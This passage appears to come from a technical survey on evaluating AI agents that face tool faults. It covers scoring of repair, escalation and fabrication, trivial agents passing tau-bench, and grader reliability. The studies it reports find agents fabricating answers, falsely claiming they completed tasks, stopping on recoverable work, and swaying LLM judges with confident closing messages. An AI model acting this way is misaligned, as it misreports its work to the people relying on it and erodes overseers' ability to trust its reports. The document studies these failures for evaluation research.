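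They tried out each edit with GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini, five times per model, and inspected the results that scored below 0.1 out of 1. They sorted these into three groups:

- warranted failures, where the model's output really was poor;
- parser failures, where the content was right but the parser rejected it over a small difference in format;
- ambiguous cases, which needed a closer look.

For parser failures, they made the parser tolerate harmless differences, such as extra spaces or a different style of quotation mark. Then they reran the tests and repeated the process until they had fixed every problem they had found.

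A more tolerant parser might start to pass bad outputs, so Laban and colleagues also deliberately deleted parts of each kind of document. With *K* of *N* blocks missing, the score could be no higher than 1 − *K*/*N*. For example, an invoice list missing three of its eight entries could score at most 0.625. This check catches parsers that overlook deletions, but not necessarily ones that overlook altered values. Inspecting only low-scoring outputs can reveal right content that the parser marked wrong, but not wrong content that it marked right, so reading a sample of high-scoring outputs as well would help.

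### Four quantities to measure

An evaluation of repair needs at least four figures: how often outputs are valid on the first try, how often they are valid after repair, how often valid outputs are correct, and how often a repair changes a value. It needs all four because each can change without the others. Shen reports validity on the first try and after repair. Wrenn and colleagues report validity after repair and, for a sample of workflows, estimate how often valid outputs are correct. Karumuri and colleagues discarded any record that was still invalid after three retries, so their quality scores cover only valid records.

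In a hypothetical test, an agent writes 100 invoice records. On the first try, 80 are valid, and 72 of those have the right content. A repair loop then makes 16 of the other 20 valid, and 8 of those have the right content. In 6 of the 16, the repair changed a value.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-try validity | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Validity after repair | 96 / 100 | 96% |
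| Correctness given validity | (72 + 8) / 96 | 83% |
| Repairs that changed a value | 6 / 16 | 38% |

Repair raises validity by 16 percentage points but adds only 8 correct records. It also doubles the number of wrong records entering the accounts system, from 8 to 16. Of the records that are valid without repair, 90% are correct, compared with only 50% of the repaired records, so correctness is worth reporting separately for the two groups.

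To check whether a repair changed a value, the evaluator has to keep the rejected text and compare it with the repaired record, by hand or with a lenient parser. Changing "4,000" to 4000 changes only the notation. The evaluator should separately count values that the repair adds to empty fields, since there was no original value to preserve.

Suppose the repair corrected a wrong total in one of the six changed records and replaced a right total with a wrong one in the other five. Of the ten unchanged records, seven were right. So 12 of the 16 rejected records had the right content before the repair, despite their broken JSON, and only 8 did afterwards. A repair that changed only the format would have left the accounts system with 84 correct records instead of 80.

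## How to score stopping, escalating and doing nothing

When a repair loop stops retrying and passes the record to a person, the accounts system is left without a record. That may be the best possible outcome, or one more attempt might have worked. A run without an answer is therefore harder to score than a right or wrong total, because the score depends on what else the agent could have done. The total of 4,000 is right regardless of the alternatives. "I could not read the invoices" is the best available response if the agent has no other way to reach them, but a poor one if there is an exported spreadsheet in the next folder.

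### Solvable and unsolvable tasks

The evaluator therefore has to label each faulted task as solvable or unsolvable before the run. A task is solvable if some sequence of permitted steps, within the agent's limits, still leads to the right result after the fault. The label depends on the rules as well as the fault. If a timeout clears on the third retry and there is no other source, the invoice task is solvable for an agent allowed three retries but unsolvable for one allowed two.

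RetryRealistic, the test bed of Kaynar and colleagues, shows how much an agent's success can depend on what the rules allow. They built an alternative path into every task, so in principle every honest failure was a missed opportunity. But only about 19 of the 288 runs with a locked file ended in a right answer. The locked-file runs account for 29% of all honest failures in the study. Calling all of those failures mistakes would be harsh, because DeepSeek-V4 could solve most of the same tasks once the rules let it unlock the file.

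A script can prove that a task is solvable. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a set of telephone-support tasks. Each task starts with known faults in a simulated phone or account, such as airplane mode being on, and comes with the tool calls that fix them. A program replays the calls and confirms that the problem disappears only after the last fix. An evaluator who injects tool faults could run a similar script with those faults active.

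Proving that a task is unsolvable is harder, because one failed script does not rule out other routes. The evaluator has to remove the data from every source the agent can reach, and should look closely at any surprising success. If an agent reports 4,000 on a task labeled unsolvable, either it guessed or the label is wrong.

### An agent that does nothing

Without such labels, a grader can reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks, including the original τ-bench, and ran two trivial agents on τ-bench. One returned immediately without doing anything, and the other printed all the data.

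| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the airline tasks.

τ-bench always checks the final database, but it looks for required text in the agent's messages only on some tasks. Suppose a user asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the rules and refuse. The expected database is then the original one, and if the task has no required text, an agent that never opens the booking passes too. So would an agent that told the user it had cancelled the flight, since nothing in the grading compares that statement with the database.

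An agent that prints all the data also passes tasks where the database should stay the same and the required text is short or copied directly from a record. The grader only checks whether the text appears anywhere in the reply, so the right value counts even among thousands of others. Printing everything passed about one more airline task out of 50 and four more retail tasks out of 115.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, where an LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". They recommend that every benchmark report the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks they audited, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, had done anything similar. It would also help to report separate scores for tasks that require an action and tasks that require a refusal. A do-nothing agent could still pass the refusal tasks, but it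 would score close to zero on the tasks that require an action.

### What later versions of τ-bench changed

τ²-bench closed the gap in its new telecom tasks. Because the phone stays broken until the last fix, doing nothing cannot solve a fixable task. Some faults have no fix, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN. According to *Tau3 Bench*, an unsigned guide to the benchmark's code, the agent passes these only if it actually calls the tool that transfers the user to a person. The guide counts 32 such tasks among the 2,285 generated ones, so an agent that transferred every user at once could pass at most 1.4%. (Barres and colleagues write that telecom grading uses only checks on the final state, so the transfer rule rests on the guide.)

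The airline and retail tasks kept the original database and message checks, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still describes success on them in terms of those checks. An agent that does nothing will therefore probably still pass any of these tasks that expects no database change and no particular message.

The answer keys also had errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task and found mistakes that had persisted into τ²-bench. At least three airline tasks with no actions in their answer key should have had some, including a cancellation and a new booking, although Zhu and colleagues had described the 38% of airline tasks as intentionally unsolvable. In another task, the key gave a passenger a $150 certificate for a delay, but the policy required the passenger to change or cancel the flight, and this passenger had done neither.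 An agent that did nothing therefore failed the original version of that task, whereas in the corrected version the agent should look up the booking and change nothing.

With the corrected keys and clearer user instructions, GPT-5's success on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. Some of the agents' apparent failures were evidently caused by faults in the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* went further and kept only 26 of the 50 tasks.

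Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026), the current successor, incorporates many of these corrections and tightens the grading. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks. Sierra did not report in its announcement how a do-nothing agent scores on the revised version. This is easy to check, and worth checking before quoting an airline score.

### Precision and recall of escalation

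Once the tasks have labels, an evaluator can score escalation like any other detection problem. Recall is the share of runs needing escalation in which the agent escalated. Precision is the share of the agent's escalations that were needed. An agent can easily maximise either one alone, reaching 100% recall by escalating every task or 100% precision by escalating only one obvious case.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on invented clinical episodes, such as a nurse-line call or a request for a repeat prescription. The agent had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person. Some episodes were complete, but in others a fact was missing, a summary was out of date, two sources disagreed, or a warning sign arrived after the request. No tool failed, but an agent that receives faulty data faces much the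 same choice.

Of the 320 test episodes, 100 required escalation. Zheng and colleagues prompted the five open-weight models, which had 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, to look for these problems and told them that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The researchers scored each decision on whether to escalate, giving +1 if it was right, −1 for an unnecessary escalation and −5 for a missed one. The precision figures below are calculated from their published rates, as is the last row, which shows a hypothetical agent that always escalates.

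| Agent | Recall | Precision | Average score, missed = −5 | Average score, missed = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 100% | −0.82 | −2.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 100% | −0.69 | −2.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 95% | 0.08 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 93% | 0.11 | −0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% | 94% | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Always escalates | 100% | 31% | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The models rarely escalated unnecessarily, but they missed between 32% and 97% of the cases that required it. With a penalty of 10 for a miss, four of the five models did worse than an agent that escalates every case without reading it. Qwen3.5-9B made the right decision in 97% of the complete episodes, so testing only those would have hidden the problem.

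The models also missed escalations in different ways. In the 100 episodes that required escalation, Qwen3-1.7B answered 91% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time. Asking a patient with chest pain another question is probably better than sending a routine reply, but both count as misses, so a full breakdown of the actions is useful alongside recall.

Zheng and colleagues then added a controller that overrides the model when the text contains certain warning phrases or the model reports low confidence. Recall rose to between 76% and 88%. Precision fell, for example from 94% to 83% for Qwen3.5-9B, but every model's score improved at the −5 penalty. However, in a separate test, each phrase detector recognised all ten of its trigger phrases but none of the ten paraphrases.

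The labels are also open to dispute. One of the researchers wrote them, and no clinicians reviewed them. In 46 of the test episodes, more than one action was acceptable. When Zheng and colleagues excluded those episodes, the controller no longer improved Qwen3.5-9B's score.

### Judging a transfer after the fact

Some benchmarks have judges decide whether stopping or escalating was appropriate. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 support conversations derived from real call transcripts. To pass, the agent had to solve the problem, transfer the customer appropriately, or appropriately refuse an out-of-scope request. It also had to follow the workflow and the company's rules, and not claim actions it never took.

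Simple rules checked whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. These rules can detect a transfer but not whether the customer needed one. Ministral-8B passed the rules in 86.8% of conversations, but five LLM judges passed it in only 10.8% on average. GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 models, passed the rules in 90.6% of conversations, and the judges passed it in 45.0%. Inappropriate transfers explain only part of the gap, because the judges also applied several other criteria.

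The judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.52 across pairs of judges. Labelling tasks in advance at least reveals such disagreements before anyone sees the results.

### Three outcomes for four models

RetryRealistic has no labels for justified stops, but it separates honest failures from fabrications. The first three columns show Kaynar and colleagues' published results for each model's 525 faulted runs, and the other columns are calculated from these.

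| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct or honest | Answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 74.1% | 44.8% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 81.4% | 51.7% | 63.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 94.5% | 73.1% | 92.5% |

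If an evaluator counts every honest failure as good handling, Llama-3.1-70B scores slightly higher than Haiku, 81.4% to 81.0%, because it fabricated 98 times and Haiku 100. Yet Haiku gave nearly twice as many right answers. The combined score is 100% minus the fabrication rate, so a right answer counts no more than an honest failure.

Honest failure is also a broad category here, covering both runs that produced no answer and runs that explained which data was unavailable. A user can act on an explanation, but if the agent runs out of steps without giving one, the user has to work out what happened.

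The last two columns come from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. If *c* is the share of correct runs and *f* the share of fabricated ones:

coverage = *c* + *f*

error among answered runs = *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Haiku is better than Llama-3.1-70B on both measures, with higher coverage and a lower error rate (23.2% against 36.2%). DeepSeek has lower coverage than Haiku but a much lower error rate, 7.5%. Its lower coverage is no disadvantage here, because it gave more right answers than Haiku and fewer wrong ones. Coverage counts both right and wrong answers, so it means little without the error rate.

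A system with useful confidence estimates can trade coverage for a lower error rate by declining the cases it is least sure of. Researchers usually plot the error rate at each level of coverage. RetryRealistic gives only one point per model, so it doesn't show what Haiku's error rate would be if it declined as often as DeepSeek. A model's stated confidence also may not show which cases it should decline. In Zheng and colleagues' healthcare test, average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 for every model and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. They tuned a rule that relied on confidence alone, and it changed none of the models' actions.

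### A penalty for fabrication

To combine the three outcomes in one number, an evaluator has to decide how bad a fabrication is. One simple scheme gives 1 point for a correct run, 0 for an honest failure and −*k* for a fabrication, which makes the average score

*c* − *k* · *f*

An agent that always stops and escalates scores 0. A real agent scores higher only when *k* is below *c* / *f*. This limit is about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, so always escalating beats it even at *k* = 1, where a fabrication loses as many points as a right answer gains. The limit is about 1.8 for Llama-3.1-70B, 3.3 for Haiku and 12.3 for DeepSeek.

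The same scheme gives a rule for a single answer. If the agent's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

At *k* = 5, the agent should answer only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. At *k* = 3.3, the threshold is 77%, which was Haiku's accuracy when it answered.

The choice of *k* hardly affects the ranking of these four models. DeepSeek is always first, and Haiku stays ahead of Llama-3.1-70B until *k* reaches nearly 80, because Haiku has about 157 more correct runs and only two more fabrications. But *k* does affect whether a model is worth using at all. At *k* = 5, DeepSeek averages 0.40 points per run and Haiku −0.32, so a company with that penalty would do better to send every faulted task to its staff than to rely on Haiku.

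These limits apply only to runs with an injected fault. In ordinary use most calls succeed, and an agent that always escalated would throw away many right answers. The limits are therefore probably higher in ordinary use, and they also depend on the mix of faults.

### Who should set the penalty

The right *k* depends on what happens after a wrong answer. If the agent reports 2,600 and an accountant checks every total, correcting the mistake may take a few minutes. The mistake is more serious if another program pays the supplier automatically, and if the number is a drug dose, it may injure someone. A benchmark's designers cannot know how the agent's answers will be used, and a model's developer has an interest in which *k* is chosen. The organisation that uses the agent is better placed to choose, ideally together with the people the agent's mistakes would harm, and before it sees the scores.

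Zheng and colleagues fixed their 5:1 ratio in advance and also reported results at 10:1. They say that neither ratio is an estimate of clinical harm or staffing costs. Benchmark designers can avoid choosing a ratio by publishing the shares of correct, fabricated and honest runs, so that readers can calculate the score with their own *k*.

A more serious objection is that the scheme treats escalation as free. Someone has to read the handover and do the task, and the user has to wait. If each honest failure costs *h*, with share *e* of all runs, the average score becomes *c* − *k* · *f* − *h* · *e*. An agent that always escalates now scores −*h*. Since *e* = 1 − (*c* + *f*), a real agent does better as long as

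*k* < *c* / *f* + *h* · (*c* + *f*) / *f*

With *h* = 0.5, Haiku's limit rises from 3.3 to about 5.5 and DeepSeek's from 12.3 to about 18.9. Penalizing escalation makes Haiku easier to justify, because an agent saves more staff time the more often it answers. Using a single *h* is a simplification, since staff may take much longer to get to the hundredth handover of the day than to the first.

A system can also reduce this burden by asking a person about one decision instead of handing over the whole task. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that asks the user to confirm only actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking. These made up 14% to 18% of steps in their tests. On the corrected airline tasks, a version with this confirmation step and a shortened conversation history raised Qwen3-Thinking's success from 58.0% to 68.7%. However, Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the user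 and answered every request for confirmation, and the requests did not lower the score. A busy customer might approve the wrong booking without reading it.

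## What a grader has to check

Every score for stopping or fabricating depends on a grader sorting the runs correctly. The grader may be a script, an LLM judge or a person. It can examine the state the agent left behind, the answer, the agent's account of what it did, or the procedure it followed. To see how these differ, suppose the user asks the agent to total the March invoices, save the total in the accounts system and report back.

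### The end state

Comparing the saved record with the expected total of 4,000 catches an incorrect total of 2,600, a missing record or a duplicate record, whatever the agent says. It misses errors that appear only in the message to the user, which can happen with corrupted reads because they often left the end state intact. It can also miss damage that nobody wrote a check for.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied this last problem using 129 mistakes that agents had made while attempting benchmark tasks. In one, an agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool had reported success. The researchers restored each environment to the moment after the mistake and let other models continue, with help ranging from none to a full repair plan. No tool had failed, but these models were in much the same position as an agent after a silent tool fault.

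One study scored whether the agent corrected an earlier mistake separately from whether the run passed the benchmark's own test. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, 84 continuations passed the test, but 40 of them left the original mistake uncorrected. In some of those, the mistake was a duplicate payment. On τ²-bench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the test in 14 to 18 of its 38 continuations at every level of help, but it never corrected a mistake without a repair plan.

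State checks can also mark a good run as a failure. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions. A check on the agent's wording accepted the alternative solution, but the database comparison rejected the same run because the database had changed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases from other benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the accepted range for numerical results was too narrow, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

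### The answer

Comparing the reported total with the ground truth catches the incorrect total of 2,600 even if the agent saves nothing. This comparison does not show whether the agent saved the record, or whether it read the invoices or guessed.

It also matters whether the grader compares the answer with the tools' outputs or with the facts. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 580 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as customer service and calendars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the response and the actions separately, and a run counted as correct only if both were. The response had to reflect the tools' outputs accurately and invent nothing, which is closer to being grounded than to being true.

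In one scenario, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. The tool returns three of the five orders, along with a stated total of five and a note that the results are partial. The agent should list the three, say what is missing and point out the discrepancy. If the tool had left out the count and the note, an agent that presented the three orders as the full list would have reflected the output accurately, and a judge applying the general rule would probably have passed it.

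The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 on a platform called Vectara, scored 82.6% for responses, 82.8% for actions and 74.8% overall. Because the overall score requires both, the three figures determine all four combinations:

| | Actions right | Actions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Response right** | 74.8% | 7.8% |
| **Response wrong** | 8.0% | 9.4% |

The response was right in about 90% of the runs with right actions and 45% of the runs with wrong ones. So the actions were informative about the response here, but one run in ten with the right actions still gave a wrong response. These figures don't measure recovery, since more than two thirds of the scenarios had nothing wrong with them. The action score is also stricter than control-flow correctness, because it requires one particular sequence of calls. (The researchers threw out scenarios that had several equally good sequences.)

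### The agent's account of what it did

An agent's final message usually describes its actions, for example "I have saved the total." A grader has to check this claim against the state or the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that it has not.

AppWorld agents report their own result by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so a script can compare that report with the actual result without interpreting prose. Advani used runs of four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder). Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This percentage covers only the failures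 left after those exclusions, not all failures.

Advani also classified 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by newer models according to the wording of the agent's last message, and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom tasks the share was only 3%, perhaps because the simulated user can check whether the phone works. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks lets the user check.

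LLM judges were poor at telling whether a run had succeeded. Advani tried five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts, and measured how often a judge was more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.640, even with the full task specification. Sonnet reached that score when Advani hid the agent's closing message, but scored 0.576 when the message was visible.

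This fits Advani's explanation that confident closing messages sway judges. Three of the judges rated runs that closed with confident language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. Some of that difference is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed.

The corresponding best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is weaker evidence than it looks. The test set contained only false successes and honest failures, so every run had failed. A perfect judge would have marked them all as failed with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

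A benchmark can avoid the problem by checking the database. In live use there may be no expected state to check against, so Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

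### The procedure

A log of the agent's calls shows whether it read the invoices, retried sensibly and avoided forbidden actions. A grader can use the log to catch the agent that guessed 4,000 without reading anything, but will miss the problem with the answer of 2,600 unless the rules include a check on the content.

AgentFaultBench shows how far procedure and end state can diverge. In the benchmark, agents handle an incident in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. They must read the supplied files, look at existing issues, create one issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short JSON message. A run gets credit for its end state if the issue and report are correct and everything else is intact. For full success, the agent must also do the required reading, verify the result and return valid JSON.

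In the main study, Sachin Gupta planned 1,944 runs on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. Each run had one of six conditions, including no fault, a rate limit that cleared after one or five seconds, and a forged verification result. Of the 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 901 were full successes. Another 318, about a quarter of all the runs that reached the right state, failed some other requirement.

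All 318 lacked valid JSON, and 311 had also skipped required reads. These failures are mostly linked, because the verification tool rejects a run with missing reads and the JSON must record that verification succeeded. An agent that skips one read therefore fails all three requirements.

The faults were not the main cause either. In clean runs with a neutral reminder, GPT-4.1 reached the right state in all 32 known cases but fully succeeded in only 17. GPT-4o mini, nominally the weakest of the three models, accounted for at most three of the 318. An evaluator who counted only full success in faulted runs would think GPT-4.1 was bad at recovering from faults, when much of the problem was that it skipped steps.

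Here the result is right but the steps are incomplete, the reverse of what happened with the 2,600. This can happen because the prompt supplies the text to be written. A correct state therefore shows that the agent carried out the writes, but not that it could have worked out what to write.

### When advice makes an agent stop

Gupta mainly asked whether advice helps an agent recover. When an agent tried to finish with required steps still open, it received either a neutral message offering one more turn or advice that listed the open steps and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

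With the advice, GPT-4o mini's full success fell from 142 to 124 of 216 runs, a drop of 8.33 percentage points. In all 20 matched pairs where the neutral version succeeded and the advised one failed, the rate limit was one or five seconds. Each time, the advised agent still had six tools available but called none of them, and reported that the rate limit had prevented it from finishing.

A grader that looked only at the agent's account would pass these 20 runs, because the agent correctly reported that the work was incomplete. They fail on procedure, because the agent should have retried when the limit would clear within seconds. Gupta changed the whole message at once and so can't show which part was responsible, though the last sentence of the advice is an obvious candidate. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the nine tasks were variants of only three incidents. For the two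 GPT-4.1 models, the differences were 0.00 and +1.06 points, and too many outcomes were missing to tell whether the advice helped or hurt.

Gupta later tested a revised recovery policy on GPT-4o mini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its advice included what had actually happened, such as the number of an issue that GitLab had created before the reply was lost. GPT-4o mini's full successes rose from 66 to 82 of 96. Sol and Claude already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome under the neutral message, so the advice couldn't improve those results. Bad advice can still hurt a strong model. In a separate experiment on the main study's tasks, Sol did 7.91 points worse in the advice condition, and all the losses came from bursts of server errors.

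### Combining the checks

A strict way to combine the checks is to require an agent to pass all of them. Cao and colleagues multiplied each τ-bench success score (1 or 0) by six other scores of 1 or 0, so any violation turned a success into a failure. On the retail tasks, this lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which moved Kimi ahead of Mistral. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

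The multiplied score does not show which kind of check the agents failed. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and published a breakdown of the violations. The categories for false statements about policy, data or the agent's own actions add up to 54% of violations for GPT-5, 67% for Kimi and 69% for Mistral. Forbidden actions make up 24% to 35%. Although the study is about procedure, most of the violations it found in these runs were wrong content that the benchmark had missed.

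Dokme and colleagues instead sort each continuation into one of four classes. Slightly simplified, the rules for tasks with a user run in this order:

1. If the agent made a change that required the user's consent without getting it, reject the run.
2. If the original mistake is still there at the end, reject it.
3. If the agent never told the user about the mistake, or claimed something that did not happen, reject it.
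4. If the task passes the benchmark's test and the user's goal is met, the run is a complete recovery.
5. If work remains and the agent says so or hands over to a person, the run is a correction only. If the agent leaves the user's goal unmet without saying so, reject it.

The fourth class, "held", is for runs with no proven violation but at least one question that cannot be answered from the record. This class is worth copying, because a grader limited to pass or fail will count missing evidence as one or the other.

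With a repair plan, the 12 models corrected 54 mistakes on τ²-bench. Of those runs, 17 were complete recoveries, 30 were corrections only, 3 were rejected and 4 were held. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten mistakes but had no complete recoveries, because the user's goal remained unmet every time.

One grading rule can change such results a great deal. In repeated runs, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely 32 times when told where the mistake was. It usually fixed the mistake first and told the user afterwards, which the rules allow. If the rules required it to explain the mistake and get the user's agreement before fixing it, only two of the 32 would count. When it was given a repair plan that told it to ask first, 43 of 44 would count under that stricter rule.

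### How far graders agree

Two graders can agree by luck, especially if they give most runs the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. For example, Advani's wording rules had labelled 100 failures as false successes and 100 as honest failures, and a person agreed with 91.5% of the labels. With an even split *p*ₑ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.415 / 0.5 = 0.83. (Advani reports 0.86.)

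Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same 216 runs in two ways:

| What the judges decided | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of behaviour, such as retry loop, drift or fabrication | 67% | 0.58 | 21% |
| Correct, fabricated or honest failure, given the ground truth | 94% | 0.91 | 33% |

Chance explains little of the difference. The judges found it harder to name the behaviour than to check the answer, probably because one run can involve a retry loop, some drift and a fabrication, and a judge has to pick one. Checking whether 2,600 equals 4,000 takes less judgement. Anyone grading steps with an LLM should therefore replace broad categories with narrow questions, such as whether the agent repeated the same call after a refusal.

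High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. The final labels in this study came from Claude Opus 5.5, so all three judges are Claude models and may share blind spots. One of the four agents they graded, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a Claude model.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cases passed. Naik and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 cases, or 93%. If the judge and the people had each passed 75% of cases, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.82, but if each had passed 95%, it would be only about 0.30. With only 60 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%.

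It also matters which cases people check. Cao and colleagues confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes that their judge, GPT-5, had flagged on the airline tasks. The flags were therefore mostly right, but this check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed in the runs it passed.

### Why a grounded answer can pass and be wrong

Some graders have no ground truth and can check only whether an answer is grounded in the tool outputs. This check would accept 2,600 because it is the correct sum of the five invoices that arrived, and it would even reject an answer of 4,000.

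The code-only version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor did not help with partial data, because a truncated reply shows no error. The full version adds an LLM that supervises the agent's steps, but only once an error has appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. It lowered fabrication on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

The monitor's value check is also lenient. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in any tool output, so an answer with one real figure and one invented figure can pass. A stricter check would wrongly reject more answers that the agent correctly calculated from several outputs.

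The monitor did worse when it relied on an LLM's opinion instead of code. An early version asked an LLM whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Catching truncated data requires evidence of how much data there should be, such as the stated total of five orders in Naik and colleagues' scenario. In a fault-injection test, where the evaluator has the ground truth, groundedness instead helps distinguish an agent that read the invoices from one that guessed 4,000.

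### Testing the grader

A grader is a program or a model, so it has bugs too. An evaluator can find many of them by grading runs whose correct verdicts are already known. For the invoice task, a small set might look like this:

| Constructed run | State | Answer | Account | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries once after a timeout, receives eight invoices, saves and reports 4,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
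| Right steps, wrong value: retries once, receives five invoices, saves and reports 2,600 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong steps, right value: gives up after one timeout, saves and reports February's 4,000, and says it read the March invoices | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No action: returns an empty reply | Fail | Fail | Nothing to check | Fault not met |
| All data dumped: retries once, prints every record in the system, saves nothing | Fail | Fail | Nothing to check | Pass |
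| Retries once, reports 4,000 and says it saved the total, but did not | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stops after a refusal and says that it has no total | Fail | No answer | Pass | Pass |

The second and third runs test whether the grader scores control flow and content separately. If the second run passes on every column, the grader is probably comparing the answer with what the agent received. If the third passes on steps, the grader may be inferring good steps from a good result. The dump shows whether the grader only searches the reply for "4,000".

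The procedure is:

1. Take the log of a real run and change one thing at a time, so that a wrong verdict points to its cause.
2. Write down the expected verdict for each column before running the grader.
3. Add harmless variations, such as "4000.00" for "4,000", which should not change any verdict.
4. Add damaged records, such as a log with no final state. The grader should return "unknown" for these.
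5. If the grader is an LLM, run it several times on each case. Then rewrite the closing message in a more confident tone without changing any claim, and check that the verdict stays the same. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion, 20% to 25% of verdicts flipped, for judges and word-based classifiers alike.
6. In the real evaluation, have a person read a sample of passes as well as failures.

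Gupta did much of this for AgentFaultBench. He ran the original grader and a second checker, which shared no code with it, on 241 constructed cases, 32 of them with malformed or unavailable data. Both programs gave the expected verdict every time, and they agreed on all 1,879 known outcomes of the main study. But both read the same saved observations, so neither could have detected an error in how the test system recorded the state of GitLab.

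The log should contain enough information to repeat the grading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision together with the agent's submission. If someone later finds that the grader wrongly rejected "4000.00", the evaluator can correct the affected scores without rerunning the agents.

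## Experiments that tell the two apart

A reliable grader can show that an agent reported 2,600 instead of 4,000, but not why. The agent may have received incomplete data, added complete data incorrectly, or skipped a step that would have exposed the gap. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to hold either the steps or the content fixed and vary the other.

### Same steps, different content

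One way is to change only what a particular call returns, as Kaynar and colleagues did when they swapped partial data for a denial. But their agents started each task from scratch on every run, so the steps before the fault could differ between runs.

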